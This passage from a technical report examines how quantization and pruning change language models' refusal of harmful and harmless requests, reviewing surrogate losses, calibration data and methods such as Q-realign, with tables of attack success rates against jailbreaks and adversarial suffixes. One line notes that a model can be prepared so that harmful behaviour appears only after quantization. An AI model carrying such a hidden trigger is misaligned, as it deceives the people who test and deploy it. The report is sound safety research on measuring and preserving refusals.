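Decoding settings can also change whether a model refuses, and most audits use greedy decoding while deployed models usually sample. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran four unquantized models on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew a refusal under some settings and compliance under others. *Q-resafe* (2025), whose audit found safety losses that varied by model and method, includes an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7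 turned a refusal by Llama-2-7B into compliance.

When sampling is on, auditors who count changed labels can mistake ordinary randomness for an effect of quantization. Kaya ran the 16-bit original of Llama-3.2-3B twice on the forced-start requests with sampling on, and the labels differed between the two runs on 18.9% of requests. Between a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build, they differed on 19.4%.

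## Why refusal is hard to write into the objective

Neither bit width nor perplexity shows which builds will lose refusals, so a designer who wants to keep them has to put refusal into the objective itself. Let L(q) be the reconstruction error of a build q, H(q) its refusal rate on harmful requests and B(q) its refusal rate on harmless ones. Let H₀ and B₀ be the original's rates. The ideal build solves a constrained problem:

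minimise L(q)

subject to H₀ − H(q) ≤ e and B(q) − B₀ ≤ d

Here e is the largest acceptable fall in refusal of harmful requests, and d is the largest acceptable rise in over-refusal. Suppose the original model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 15% of harmless ones, and the designer chooses e = 1 percentage point and d = 2 percentage points. A build must then refuse at least 89% of the harmful requests and at most 17% of the harmless ones. The best build is the one that meets both limits with the smallest reconstruction error.

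The first limit applies to refusals rather than to attack success rate (ASR) because a build that writes gibberish has a very low ASR and would pass a limit on it. That build also rarely refuses, so it fails a limit on refusals.

### Why a quantizer can't solve this directly

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, call limits of this kind rate constraints. They show that many practical goals fit the form, including a cap on churn, which a designer could add here as a third limit. A refusal rate is hard to optimize because it is an average of ones and zeros, where each reply scores one if it counts as a refusal and zero if it does not. With greedy decoding and 500 prompts, the rate can change only in steps of 0.2 percentage points. A tiny change to the weights usually changes no label, so the slope is zero and gives gradient descent no direction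 in which to adjust the weights.

When replies are sampled, the refusal rate changes smoothly with the weights. Reinforcement learning uses this by sampling whole replies, having a judge label them, and making the good ones more likely. But the gradient is very noisy when failures are rare. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, 100 sampled replies contain one failure on average. Generating and judging thousands of replies at every step takes more compute than is available to a PTQ method that works from 128 short passages.

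Even checking the constraint takes a lot of data. If quantization changes the labels of 10% of prompts with no net shift, a designer needs about 2,700 prompts to bring the margin of error on the measured shift down to 1 point (one-sided, at 95% confidence). A designer who sets e at 1 point and tests on 500 prompts therefore can't tell whether the build meets the constraint.

The usual workaround is to replace the refusal rate with a smooth surrogate S(q) that should fall as refusal improves, and to minimise L(q) + λS(q), where L(q) is the reconstruction error. The weight λ sets how much reconstruction error the optimizer will accept for a given improvement in the surrogate, but not how many refusals the quantized model may lose.

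Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which no penalty weight produces the required level. The example has a single setting x between 0 and π/2, and the aim is to minimise the error cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best choice is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and the error is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x. For any λ below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For any λ above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and the error rises to 1. At λ = 1 the two ends tie, so no λ leads to π/6. This happens because of the curved shape of the trade-off, and neural networks are not guaranteed to have a better-behaved one.

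When a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it takes trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a task in which half of a network's weights had to be zero, and a systematic search for the right penalty weight took seven full training runs. In a second task, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and none of the penalty weights they tried hit that target.

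The weight is just as hard to interpret in safety-aware quantization. Wee and colleagues varied the weight on their contrastive loss, which pushes the quantized model away from its version before instruction tuning. At weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, Llama-3.1-8B had safety scores of 58.6, 58.7, 58.1, 60.1 and 59.0, respectively. Some of that variation may be noise, but a designer with a particular e in mind could not use these scores to choose the right weight.

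Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that take the limit as an input. In the Lagrangian approach, the weight on a constraint rises while the model violates it and falls once the model meets it with room to spare. This reached the 70% target over a wide range of step sizes. The approach still needs a gradient, so Cotter and colleagues use a smooth surrogate to update the model and the true rate to adjust the weight. Their guarantee applies to a random mixture of at most one more model than there are constraints. For limits on refusal and over-refusal, that could mean storing three builds and picking one at random for each request, which defeats much of the purpose of compression. Cotter and colleagues also produce single models this way, but without the guarantee. A model that meets a constraint on its training prompts can also violate it on new ones.

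### When a single refusal survives rounding

Whether a quantized model keeps a particular refusal depends on how rounding error changes its preference between refusing and complying. The derivation below is this report's own. Xu and colleagues and *The Vulnerability Window* start from a similar margin between refusing and complying but model the error as random noise.

Let m be the original's margin on the first token, in logits (the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities), with a positive m meaning that the original prefers to refuse. Let E be the rounding error, written as one long list with an entry for every weight, and let g be the gradient of m, which lists how fast m changes as each weight increases. For a small error, the margin in the quantized build is approximately

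m + g·E

where g·E multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of E and adds up the results. The refusal survives if this sum is still above zero.

Two weights are enough to show the consequences. Let g = (6, −8) and m = 0.3, and consider three rounding errors that all have the same length, 0.05:

| Rounding error E | g·E | New margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04) | 0.18 + 0.32 = +0.5 | 0.8 | Refuses more firmly |
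| (0.04, 0.03) | 0.24 − 0.24 = 0 | 0.3 | No change |
| (−0.03, 0.04) | −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.5 | −0.2 | Complies |

The size of the error limits how much it can change the refusal margin, and its direction determines the actual change within that limit. The length of g is 10, so an error of length 0.05 can move the margin by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and any refusal with a larger margin would survive. An 8-bit grid over the same range has steps 17 times finer than a 4-bit grid, which lowers the limit to about 0.03.

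The standard layer objective doesn't depend on the sign of the quantization error. In weight-only quantization, a weight error E changes the layer's output by EX, where X is the calibration input. The objective minimizes ||EX||², which is the same for E and −E. An error of (0.03, −0.04) that strengthens the refusal therefore gets the same score as an error of (−0.03, 0.04) that breaks it. More calibration text can't fix this, because the two scores are equal for every X.

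Matching the original's output probabilities has nearly the same limitation. KL divergence from the original is zero when there is no error and is never negative, so for small errors it grows with the square of the error and barely depends on its sign. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that several quantizers already minimise a second-order expansion of the loss, which is also a squared measure of the error. The margin instead changes in direct proportion to the error. This would explain Kaya's finding that halving the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B removed about seven-eighths of the likelihood loss but less than half of the shift in compliance.

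Reducing the overall error still helps, since it lowers the limit on how far any margin can move. But as Xu and colleagues make explicit, lower error in the channels that carry refusal leads to fewer lost refusals only if the chance of losing one rises steadily with the distortion. The three errors in the table are equally large but have different results, so they violate that assumption.

The same rounding error also acts on harmless requests. Suppose a harmless question with alarming words has a margin of −0.3, so the original model answers it, and its gradient is also (6, −8). The error (0.03, −0.04) raises the margin to 0.2, so the build refuses the question. A quantizer can protect refusals without adding over-refusals only to the extent that harmful and harmless requests have different gradients. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B refused more jailbreak-style prompts, whether or not they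 were harmful, as if the two gradients were similar.

The condition is only a guide, because it describes one choice between two tokens. A model can refuse or comply in many ways, and it can change course partway through a reply. Kaya found that many replies from the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B opened with what looked like a refusal and then began to comply. A test that checked only for a positive margin on the opening token would classify all of these as refusals.

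It also assumes that g stays constant as the weights move, which is less accurate for larger errors. At 4 bits, quantization flips a few decisions that should have been safe. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, one 4-bit floating-point build flipped 11 of the 18,125 decisions on which the original was at least 90% confident. The language-model judges in *The Vulnerability Window* flipped decisions whose margins were three to five times the typical quantization noise. At W4A4, rounding the activations adds an error that differs for every input, so E is no longer a fixed list of weight changes.

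Finally, m and g are specific to each prompt, so a designer can compute them for the prompts in a calibration set but not for a jailbreak that nobody has written yet.

### What the designer has to decide

Even with a perfect optimizer, the constrained problem would leave several choices open.

One difficulty is deciding which model's refusals to preserve. The full-precision original is the natural reference, but its refusals may already be damaged. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on an instruction dataset. The model then complied with 3% of harmful requests when the training data was clean and 40% when 5% of the examples were harmful. A quantized build that copied the second model perfectly would satisfy e = 0 and still comply with two in five harmful requests. Tan and colleagues therefore take their safety signal from the chat model as it was before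 fine-tuning.

Wee and colleagues push the quantized model to imitate the instruction-tuned model and to avoid imitating the pre-trained one. Those two models differ in everything that instruction tuning taught, including tone and format, and in some models little of this concerns safety. Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of the models they tested, had no explicit safety training.

A model that passes its safety tests may still be unsafe after quantization because, as Kaya notes, someone can prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only once it is quantized.

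The designer also has to choose the prompts that represent "harmful" and "harmless". As in an audit, plainly harmful requests are not enough, and the share of prompts near the boundary varies widely between sets. *Sirius-Tiamat* found that a small classification model's decisions had a margin below one on 4% of items from its own family of tasks and 59% of items from public test sets. This difference explained much of why the same compression recipe flipped more decisions on the public sets. That model picks options instead of writing replies, but the problem is the same for refusal. A quantizer tuned on clear-cut requests could look safe on similar ones and fail on jailbreaks.

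Harmless prompts raise the same issue. Tan and colleagues calibrate on 150 harmful and 50 benign inputs. Ordinary benign requests help preserve general ability, but only harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, can limit over-refusal during calibration.

#### Copying refusals or strengthening them

A method that copies refusal is meant to make the quantized build refuse exactly what the original refused. The target is clear, and nobody has to write new replies because the method can use the original's outputs. But it also preserves the original's mistakes, including refusals of safe prompts. Qwen2.5-3B refused 26.0% of the safe XSTest prompts at 16 bits, and its 4-bit build refused 6.4 percentage points fewer, though the difference was not significant after correction. Users might welcome that change, but a copying objective would penalise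 it.

A method that strengthens refusal pushes the quantized model to refuse more than the original did. This can offset refusals lost to rounding, and it is the only option when the original is already unsafe. The drawback is usually over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured over-refusal in unquantized models trained to refuse by different methods, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and ORPO, a form of preference training. All figures are percentages.

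| Model and training | ASR, jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | ASR, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| + fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| + ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| + fine-tuning with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

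Every form of training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate (ASR) but made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Supervised fine-tuning did worst, with only a modest gain against jailbreaks and refusals of more than half of the safe prompts. But fine-tuning with reasoning cut Gemma-2-9B's ASR on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 72.1% to 7.9% and left over-refusal below 1%. Because the trade-off varies this much, a designer who strengthens refusal has to measure over-refusal each time.

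Strengthening also makes a comparison with the original harder to interpret. If a build refuses more than its original, the extra refusals may come from the added training, which might have improved the 16-bit model just as much. Tan and colleagues' main results are at W8A8, where ordinary quantization seldom does much harm, so their large safety gains are better read as repairing a damaged model than as protecting against rounding.

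#### How much over-refusal to accept

The limits e and d are value judgements, and equal limits don't mean equal harm. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 500 are harmless but borderline. If refusal of the harmful requests falls by 2 points and over-refusal rises by 2 points, the model answers 2 more harmful requests and refuses 10 more harmless ones. Setting e = d = 2 treats these as equally acceptable limits, however much harm each does. The right balance would differ between a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers. A designer has to make this choice openly when writing down e and d, whereas using a penalty weight leaves it unstated.

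### What the surrogates measure

The refusal rate has no usable gradient, so the result depends heavily on the surrogate used in its place. Researchers optimise or report four main kinds, and each tracks refusal only under a further assumption.

| Surrogate | What it measures | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice safety knowledge | How often the model picks the safe option in a quiz | A model that knows the safe answer also refuses |
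| First-token probability | How likely the reply is to open as a refusal | The rest of the reply follows its opening |
| Activation separation | How far apart harmful and harmless requests lie inside the model | The model turns that separation into refusals |
| Preference pairs | How much likelier a written refusal is than a written compliant reply | The model's own replies resemble one of the two |

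#### Multiple-choice safety knowledge

Wee and colleagues evaluate safety mainly with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven kinds of safety question. Instruction tuning raised the score by 7 to 12 points in the three model families for which they report results with and without it. But the pre-trained Qwen2-7B scored 61.9% without instruction tuning, while Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 50.0% despite extensive safety training. Choosing the safe answer depends mostly on knowledge and reading comprehension, so a quantizer that preserved those abilities could raise the score even if the quantized model refused fewer requests.

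Wee and colleagues also plotted SafetyBench scores against attack success rate on AdvBench for quantized copies of Qwen2-7B. Their own method did best on both measures. They report that most of the other methods made the model lose safety knowledge, become easier to jailbreak, or both. A designer who looked only at SafetyBench scores would miss the greater vulnerability to jailbreaks.

How a multiple-choice test is scored can reverse the apparent effect of quantization. Abbas and colleagues scored the same questions in two ways, by the probability of each full answer and by the probability of its letter. On HaluEval, which tests whether models prefer correct answers to invented ones, 4-bit quantization raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 9.8 points under the first method and lowered it by 13.6 under the second. Across models and tests, the two estimates of quantization's effect correlated at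 only 0.10, though measurement noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77. Part of the cause is that 4-bit quantization changes which answer position a model favours, a preference unrelated to safety.

#### First-token probability

The probability that a reply's first token begins a refusal is closer to the behaviour itself and has a gradient. It is a suitable measure for a shift like Llama-3.2-3B's, which depended on how the reply opened.

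Qwen2.5-3B's shift came mostly later in the reply, so a loss on the first token would have had little influence on it. The first token can also be ambiguous, since "I" begins both "I cannot help" and "I can help".

Averaging over prompts hides further failures. Suppose the original model opens with a refusal with probability 0.90 on one prompt and 0.55 on another, and the quantized build does so with probabilities 0.99 and 0.48. The average has risen from 0.725 to 0.735, but if the alternative in each case is a compliant opening, the build now complies with the second request under greedy decoding. The average rose only because of the first prompt, where the refusal was never at risk. A loss that gives extra weight to small margins would avoid this particular mistake.

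Kadadekar tested a related measure, the change in how spread out the first-token probabilities are, but it did not separate the builds that had lost refusals from the others (p = 0.61). The wording of whole replies was more informative. Builds that refused less tended to lose their stock opening phrase, start their replies in more varied ways, and write longer refusal-like text. A score built from these features flagged all ten builds that had lost at least 10 points of refusal with little or no drop in quality, and put 23 of the 45 quantized builds in its low-risk group. Kadadekar fitted the score to these same builds, so it may do worse on others. The score also needs finished replies, so it can screen builds but cannot serve as a loss.

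#### Activation separation

Tan and colleagues optimise how clearly the compressed model separates harmful from harmless inputs internally. They use this as a stand-in for refusal, which they say is harder to manipulate directly. Their probe loss pushes the internal representations of harmful inputs away from a boundary learned on the aligned model. In that model, simple classifiers told harmful and harmless inputs apart with over 90% accuracy at every layer.

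In the main experiment, separation and behaviour improved together. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on data that was 5% harmful, ASR fell from 40.4% to 7.9%. Under stronger compression, however, a lower ASR no longer meant better behaviour. In a related test with 10% harmful data, the W8A8 build had an ASR of 8.7% and an accuracy of 47.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The W4A4 build had an ASR of only 2.9%, but its accuracy was 28.4%, close to guessing among four options. Tan and colleagues report that its replies had become less coherent and call the lower ASR meaningless. Calibrating only on harmful inputs also lowered ASR sharply and made the replies incoherent.

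A model can also separate harmful inputs clearly from harmless ones internally and still comply with the harmful ones. The builds that lost over 50 points of refusal while their refusal direction barely changed had already suggested this. Pushing harmful inputs further out could also move harmless inputs that sound alarming, and the model might then refuse them. Tan and colleagues measured harmful compliance and accuracy but not over-refusal, so their results don't show whether this happened.

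#### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred reply (here a refusal) and a rejected reply (a compliant answer). The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss covers whole replies, so it avoids the narrow focus on the first token.

A loss that depends only on the likelihood of the refusal relative to a compliant answer can improve while the refusal itself becomes less likely. Suppose the log-probabilities are −20 for the refusal and −21 for the compliant answer, and training changes them to −22 and −30. The gap has grown from 1 to 8, but the refusal is now about seven times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other replies, some of which may be compliant answers in different words. Many preference methods add a term that limits this drift.

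The model also learns only about prompts like those in the pairs. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, preference training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR on StrongREJECT to 1.2%, but the model still complied with 21.8% of jailbreaks and refused 34.4% of safe prompts. Pairs in which the preferred reply is a helpful answer to a borderline request would counter that over-refusal, but collecting them takes extra work.

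## Changing the layer-by-layer loss

Most PTQ methods quantize a model one layer at a time, so the layer's loss is the first place to try to protect refusal. A designer can either keep the usual reconstruction error and add harmful requests to the calibration set, or change the loss so that harmful and harmless inputs have different targets.

### How the calibration set chooses the rounding

Take one row of a layer's weight matrix, and let e be its rounding errors, one for each weight. In weight-only quantization, the reconstruction error averaged over the n tokens of the calibration set is

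eᵀHe, where H = XXᵀ / n

Each diagonal entry of H is the mean square of one input to the layer, and each off-diagonal entry is the mean product of two inputs. The calibration text affects the loss only through H, so two calibration sets with the same H give the same ranking of possible roundings, whatever the texts are about.

A row of two weights shows how much this matters. Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 0.3, and the quantizer must store each as 0 or 1. On ordinary text the two inputs usually rise and fall together, which gives H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. On harmful requests one input is positive whenever the other is negative, which gives H = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. The table shows the loss for each possible rounding.

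| Stored weights | Error e | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on harmful requests | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−0.4, −0.3) | 0.466 | 0.010 | 0.476 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.3) | 0.126 | 0.810 | 0.936 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.7) | 0.146 | 1.210 | 1.356 |
| (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.7) | 1.606 | 0.010 | 1.616 |

A quantizer calibrated on ordinary text chooses (1, 0). When both inputs are 1, the original row outputs 0.7 and the stored weights output 1, which is closer to 0.7 than 0 or 2 would be. On a harmful request with inputs 1 and −1, the original outputs 0.1, but the stored weights still output 1. If the calibration set includes harmful requests, the quantizer chooses (0, 0) instead. The stored weights then output 0 on the harmful request, close to the original 0.1, but the loss on ordinary text rises from 0.126 to 0.466.

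The sum gives both kinds of text equal weight. In a real calibration set, the weight of each kind depends on how many tokens it supplies and how large its activations are. In this example, the choice changes only once harmful requests supply about 30% of the tokens. Fifty harmful requests of 20 tokens each, added to 128 passages of 1,000 tokens each, would supply less than 1%. A designer who adds a few short harmful requests to a standard calibration set may get almost the same build as without them.

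Even a well-balanced calibration set can only help the quantized model copy the original, because the loss still ignores the sign of the error. Adding harmful requests to the set makes the layer match the original's outputs more closely on those requests, but it can't restore refusals that the original has already lost.

### Inputs outside the calibration set

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, work out when a rounding with lower loss on the calibration set has higher loss on new inputs. Suppose the new inputs vary more along some direction u, so that H becomes H + t·uuᵀ, where t is the strength of the change. The loss of a rounding then rises by t(e·u)². In the example, let u = (1, −1). The loss rises by 0.81t for (1, 0) and by 0.01t for (0, 0). On ordinary text, the loss for (1, 0) was lower by 0.34, so (0, 0) becomes the better rounding once t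 exceeds 0.34 / 0.80, or 0.425. An unfamiliar jailbreak could have this effect if it produced activations that were rare in the calibration set.

Reducing a layer's error can also make the model worse on text like the calibration text. Zhao and colleagues took a 3-bit AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and changed the stored codes one layer at a time, each time reducing that layer's error on the calibration text. Of 560 changes, 413 raised the model's perplexity on held-out text from the same collection. In a GPTQ build, 264 of 560 did. In another test of the AWQ build, 18 of 32 changes raised perplexity on the calibration text itself. None of these tests measured refusal, but they make it unlikely that reducing layer error on harmful requests guarantees more refusals.

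Their remedy, distributionally robust quantization (DRQ), adds a penalty for the worst direction that new inputs could take. For a single row it minimises

eᵀHe + α · max (e·u)²

where the maximum covers all directions u of a standard size and α sets how much change in the inputs to allow for. DRQ measures that size in a way that allows larger changes along directions where the calibration inputs were small. It then searches for better codes on the existing grid, so the build runs exactly as fast as before. In one layer of the AWQ build, lowering the calibration error further raised perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, by 0.69%. DRQ accepted a slightly higher calibration error and lowered perplexity by 0.32%.

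*JARQ* (2026) uses a simpler penalty, ν² times the squared rounding error. This is the same as adding ν² to every diagonal entry of H, as if the calibration set contained a little variation in every direction. Such penalties might protect refusals on prompts nobody has written yet, since they don't require a list of harmful requests. They also limit error in directions that may have nothing to do with safety, which can leave more error in the directions that do.

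### Safety prompts in pruning

The most direct test of safety prompts as calibration data comes from pruning. Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input over the calibration set, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights, so which weights remain depends on the calibration set.

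They compared two calibration sets. The first, Align, contains the requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused, out of 420 harmful requests from AdvBench, together with its refusals. The second is Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, with safety-related prompts removed. They then tested the pruned models on 100 other AdvBench requests. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. In the last two columns, the attacker changed how the model samples tokens.

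| Model | Plain requests | Adversarial suffixes | Sampling attack, chat format | Sampling attack, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 16 | 9 | 0.6 | 27 |
| Llama-2, pruned with Align | 17 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Llama-2, pruned with Alpaca | 17 | 24 | 2.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3, original | 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3, pruned with Align | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3, pruned with Alpaca | 4 | 13 | 11.2 | 12 |

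The models pruned with Align were at least as safe as those pruned with Alpaca in every comparison. The gap was widest for adversarial suffixes and small or absent for plain requests. Even with safety prompts, suffixes still worked more often after pruning than before.

The experiment has several limitations. The calibration and test requests come from the same collection, so the result may not extend to other kinds of harmful request. With 100 test requests, differences of a few points could be chance. The scoring uses keywords, and the study doesn't measure over-refusal, an obvious risk when the calibration set contains only refusals.

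Safety calibration also reduced general ability somewhat. On average across five standard tests, the Align version of Llama-2 scored 1.7 points lower than the Alpaca version, and the Align version of Llama-3 scored 0.3 points lower.

The refusal direction was again a poor predictor of behaviour. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.35 after pruning with Align and 0.54 after pruning with Alpaca. In Llama-3, the figures were 0.73 and 0.90. The Align version of each model was safer, even though its refusal direction had moved further from the original. Chhabra and Khalili argue, however, that a change in the refusal direction goes with a loss of safety.

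Retraining experiments suggest that safety data can restore over-refusal along with refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from small models and retrained what remained. Before pruning, a Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety prompts brought back both kinds of refusal. After retraining on a mixture without safety prompts, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of benign ones. A quantizer that copies the original model's outputs on safety prompts could likewise reproduce its mistakes.

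Adding more safety-relevant calibration data can eventually reduce safety. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) varied the number of calibration samples from 2 to 512 for a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Safety peaked at around 64 samples and then gradually declined.

#### Whether the pruning results carry over

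Pruning sets some weights to zero, while quantization moves weights by small amounts. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the two cause different kinds of failure. After Wanda removed half the weights, 22.0% of replies were coherent refusals and 22.0% were incoherent. With 4-bit NF4 quantization, 33.9% were coherent refusals and 1.9% were incoherent. Safety prompts might help Wanda mainly by preventing damage that 4-bit rounding rarely causes.

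The effect of calibration data probably also depends on how a method uses it. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) removed 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B using several calibration sets. Scores on tests of general ability differed between the best and worst sets by 4.4 points with Wanda and 18.8 points with SparseGPT. SparseGPT uses the calibration data both to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the ones that remain, much as GPTQ adjusts later weights to compensate for earlier errors. AWQ uses the data only to choose its scaling and clipping parameters. Safety prompts may therefore have more effect on GPTQ than on AWQ, although the experiment did not isolate this cause or test refusal.

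### Calibration text in quantization

For quantized weights, most of the evidence about calibration text concerns ability. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) compared five calibration sets for a 3-bit GPTQ build of Qwen3-4B. The build averaged 28% accuracy when calibrated on Wikipedia text and 65% when calibrated on mathematical reasoning generated by the 16-bit model. Its chains of reasoning were also less than half as long with the reasoning text. Ordinary chat dialogues did worse than the reasoning text. If refusal behaves like reasoning, the best calibration text would be the original model's refusals.

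That analogy has not held up well so far. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recalibrated GPTQ and AWQ builds on 1,000 worked solutions to mathematical problems instead of C4. This helped slightly, but the safety breakdown seen with C4 remained, so text in the model's usual style was evidently not enough to prevent it. The solutions contained no refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals would have worked better.

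Xu and colleagues do calibrate on safety prompts, but for the key-value cache instead of the weights. Their procedure for reducing refusal losses uses 63 prompts, including 19 direct harmful requests and 23 jailbreaks. This set is also one of their five test sets, so the few results on it are not an independent check. They also test for over-refusal.

*Q-resafe* compares benign and harmful data for several quantizers, but those quantizers also fine-tune the model on the data, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of calibration alone.

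Chhabra and Khalili's pruning experiment therefore has no clear counterpart for quantized weights. They calibrated their AWQ builds only on AWQ's standard text, a sample from a large general collection called the Pile. A counterpart would take little compute. A researcher could quantize one model with GPTQ twice, once with ordinary text and once with the same number of tokens of harmful requests paired with refusals, then compare the two builds on harmful requests from a different source, jailbreaks and borderline harmless prompts. Repeating the test with several samples of each kind of text would matter, because small differences in rounding can shift refusal on their own.

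### Q-realign's separate losses

Tan and colleagues change the loss itself in their method, Q-realign. It is meant for a safe chat model that loses many of its refusals when a company fine-tunes it on its own data. The company will often quantize the model before deploying it anyway, so Q-realign uses that step to restore the refusals.

They first looked for traces of the damage inside the model. To measure how well each layer separated harmful from benign inputs, they divided the distance between the two groups' average activations by the typical distance of an activation from its own group's average. Fine-tuning lowered this ratio in most layers. They also decoded replies from intermediate layers. In the original chat model, decoding from about layer 20 onward produced refusals of nearly all harmful requests. After fine-tuning on data with a larger share of harmful examples, refusals stayed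 below 20% even at layer 30. These rates are rough because the keyword list for detecting refusals includes terms unrelated to refusing, such as "creativity" and "awesome coffee".

#### Training the probes

The method begins with a probe for each layer, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless inputs. Tan and colleagues average the layer's activations over all tokens of an input to get a single vector h. Sparse logistic regression, which sets many of its coefficients to zero, then learns a vector w and a number b so that the score

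w·h + b

is positive for harmful inputs and negative for harmless ones. They train the probes on the chat model as it was before fine-tuning, with 500 harmful inputs from a safety dataset called BeaverTails and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and hold back a fifth of them for testing. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The company can reuse the probes for every fine-tuned version of the same chat model.

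#### Two targets in one loss

During quantization, the loss for each layer depends on the type of input. For a harmless input it is the usual reconstruction error, measured against the fine-tuned model, so the build keeps what the model learned in fine-tuning. For a harmful input it is

λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

where ĥ is the averaged activation in the quantized model and λ sets how much this term counts. Leaving λ aside, the loss is 1.31 at a score of −1, 0.69 at 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. It falls steeply while a harmful input is on the harmless side of the boundary and flattens out once the input is well across.

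Unlike reconstruction error, this term depends on the direction of the change. Suppose a harmful input has a score of 1. One rounding error raises the score to 2, and the opposite error lowers it to 0. The squared change is the same in both cases, but the probe loss is 0.13 in the first and 0.69 in the second. The term therefore favors the error that moves the input towards the harmful side.

The loss never reaches zero, so it keeps rewarding higher scores, even above the original chat model's score. Q-realign therefore strengthens the internal signal instead of copying it. Harmful inputs have no reconstruction term, so only the harmless inputs, which share the same quantization parameters, preserve the rest of the layer's computation.

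The ratio of harmful to harmless inputs then matters. Tan and colleagues use three harmful inputs for every harmless one by default. With equal numbers of each, the share of harmful replies to harmful requests rose from 8.7% to 15.8%, and accuracy did not improve.

#### What the quantizer adjusts

Q-realign builds on OmniQuant, an existing PTQ method with two kinds of adjustable parameters, and does not retrain the weights directly. Smoothing parameters shift and rescale each activation channel, then compensate for this in the next weights and biases. Without rounding, the output would stay the same, so these parameters affect it only by changing the rounding errors. Clipping parameters set the limits beyond which the quantizer cuts off large weights.

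Gradient descent adjusts both kinds of parameter one layer at a time. It makes 5 passes over the calibration set for layers in the first half of the model and 15 for those in the second half, because Tan and colleagues expect activations near the output to matter more for safety.

Clipping may explain how an 8-bit method can change behaviour so much. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and the quantizer learns to clip them at −0.8 and 0.8. An 8-bit grid over that range has steps of about 0.006, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.003. Clipping moves a weight of 1.0 by 0.2, more than 60 times as far. Q-realign can therefore change some weights much more than ordinary 8-bit rounding would. Tan and colleagues don't separate the effects of clipping and smoothing, so how much each contributes is unknown.

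### The main test at 8 bits

In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca five times, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% harmful examples in the data. They quantized each model to W8A8 with Q-realign and tested it on harmful requests from AdvBench. The harmful score (another name for ASR) is the percentage of replies that a trained classifier labeled harmful. Accuracy is the score on MMLU.

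The Q-realign paper compares its method with ordinary fine-tuning and four defences. Lisa balances the new task against safety during fine-tuning. PTST leaves the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adds it back when the model is in use. During training, Panacea learns a perturbation that restores safety afterwards. SafeLoRA projects the fine-tuned changes onto directions associated with safety. All figures are percentages.

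| Method | Harmful score, clean data | Harmful score, 20% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.07 | 50.96 | 37.34 | 47.88 |
| SafeLoRA | 2.50 | 40.96 | 30.46 | 46.74 |
| Panacea | 2.10 | 41.35 | 22.38 | 47.48 |
| Lisa | 1.70 | 23.27 | 14.57 | 47.72 |
| PTST | 0.96 | 19.61 | 12.73 | 47.20 |
| Q-realign | 0.77 | 10.97 | 7.64 | 47.19 |

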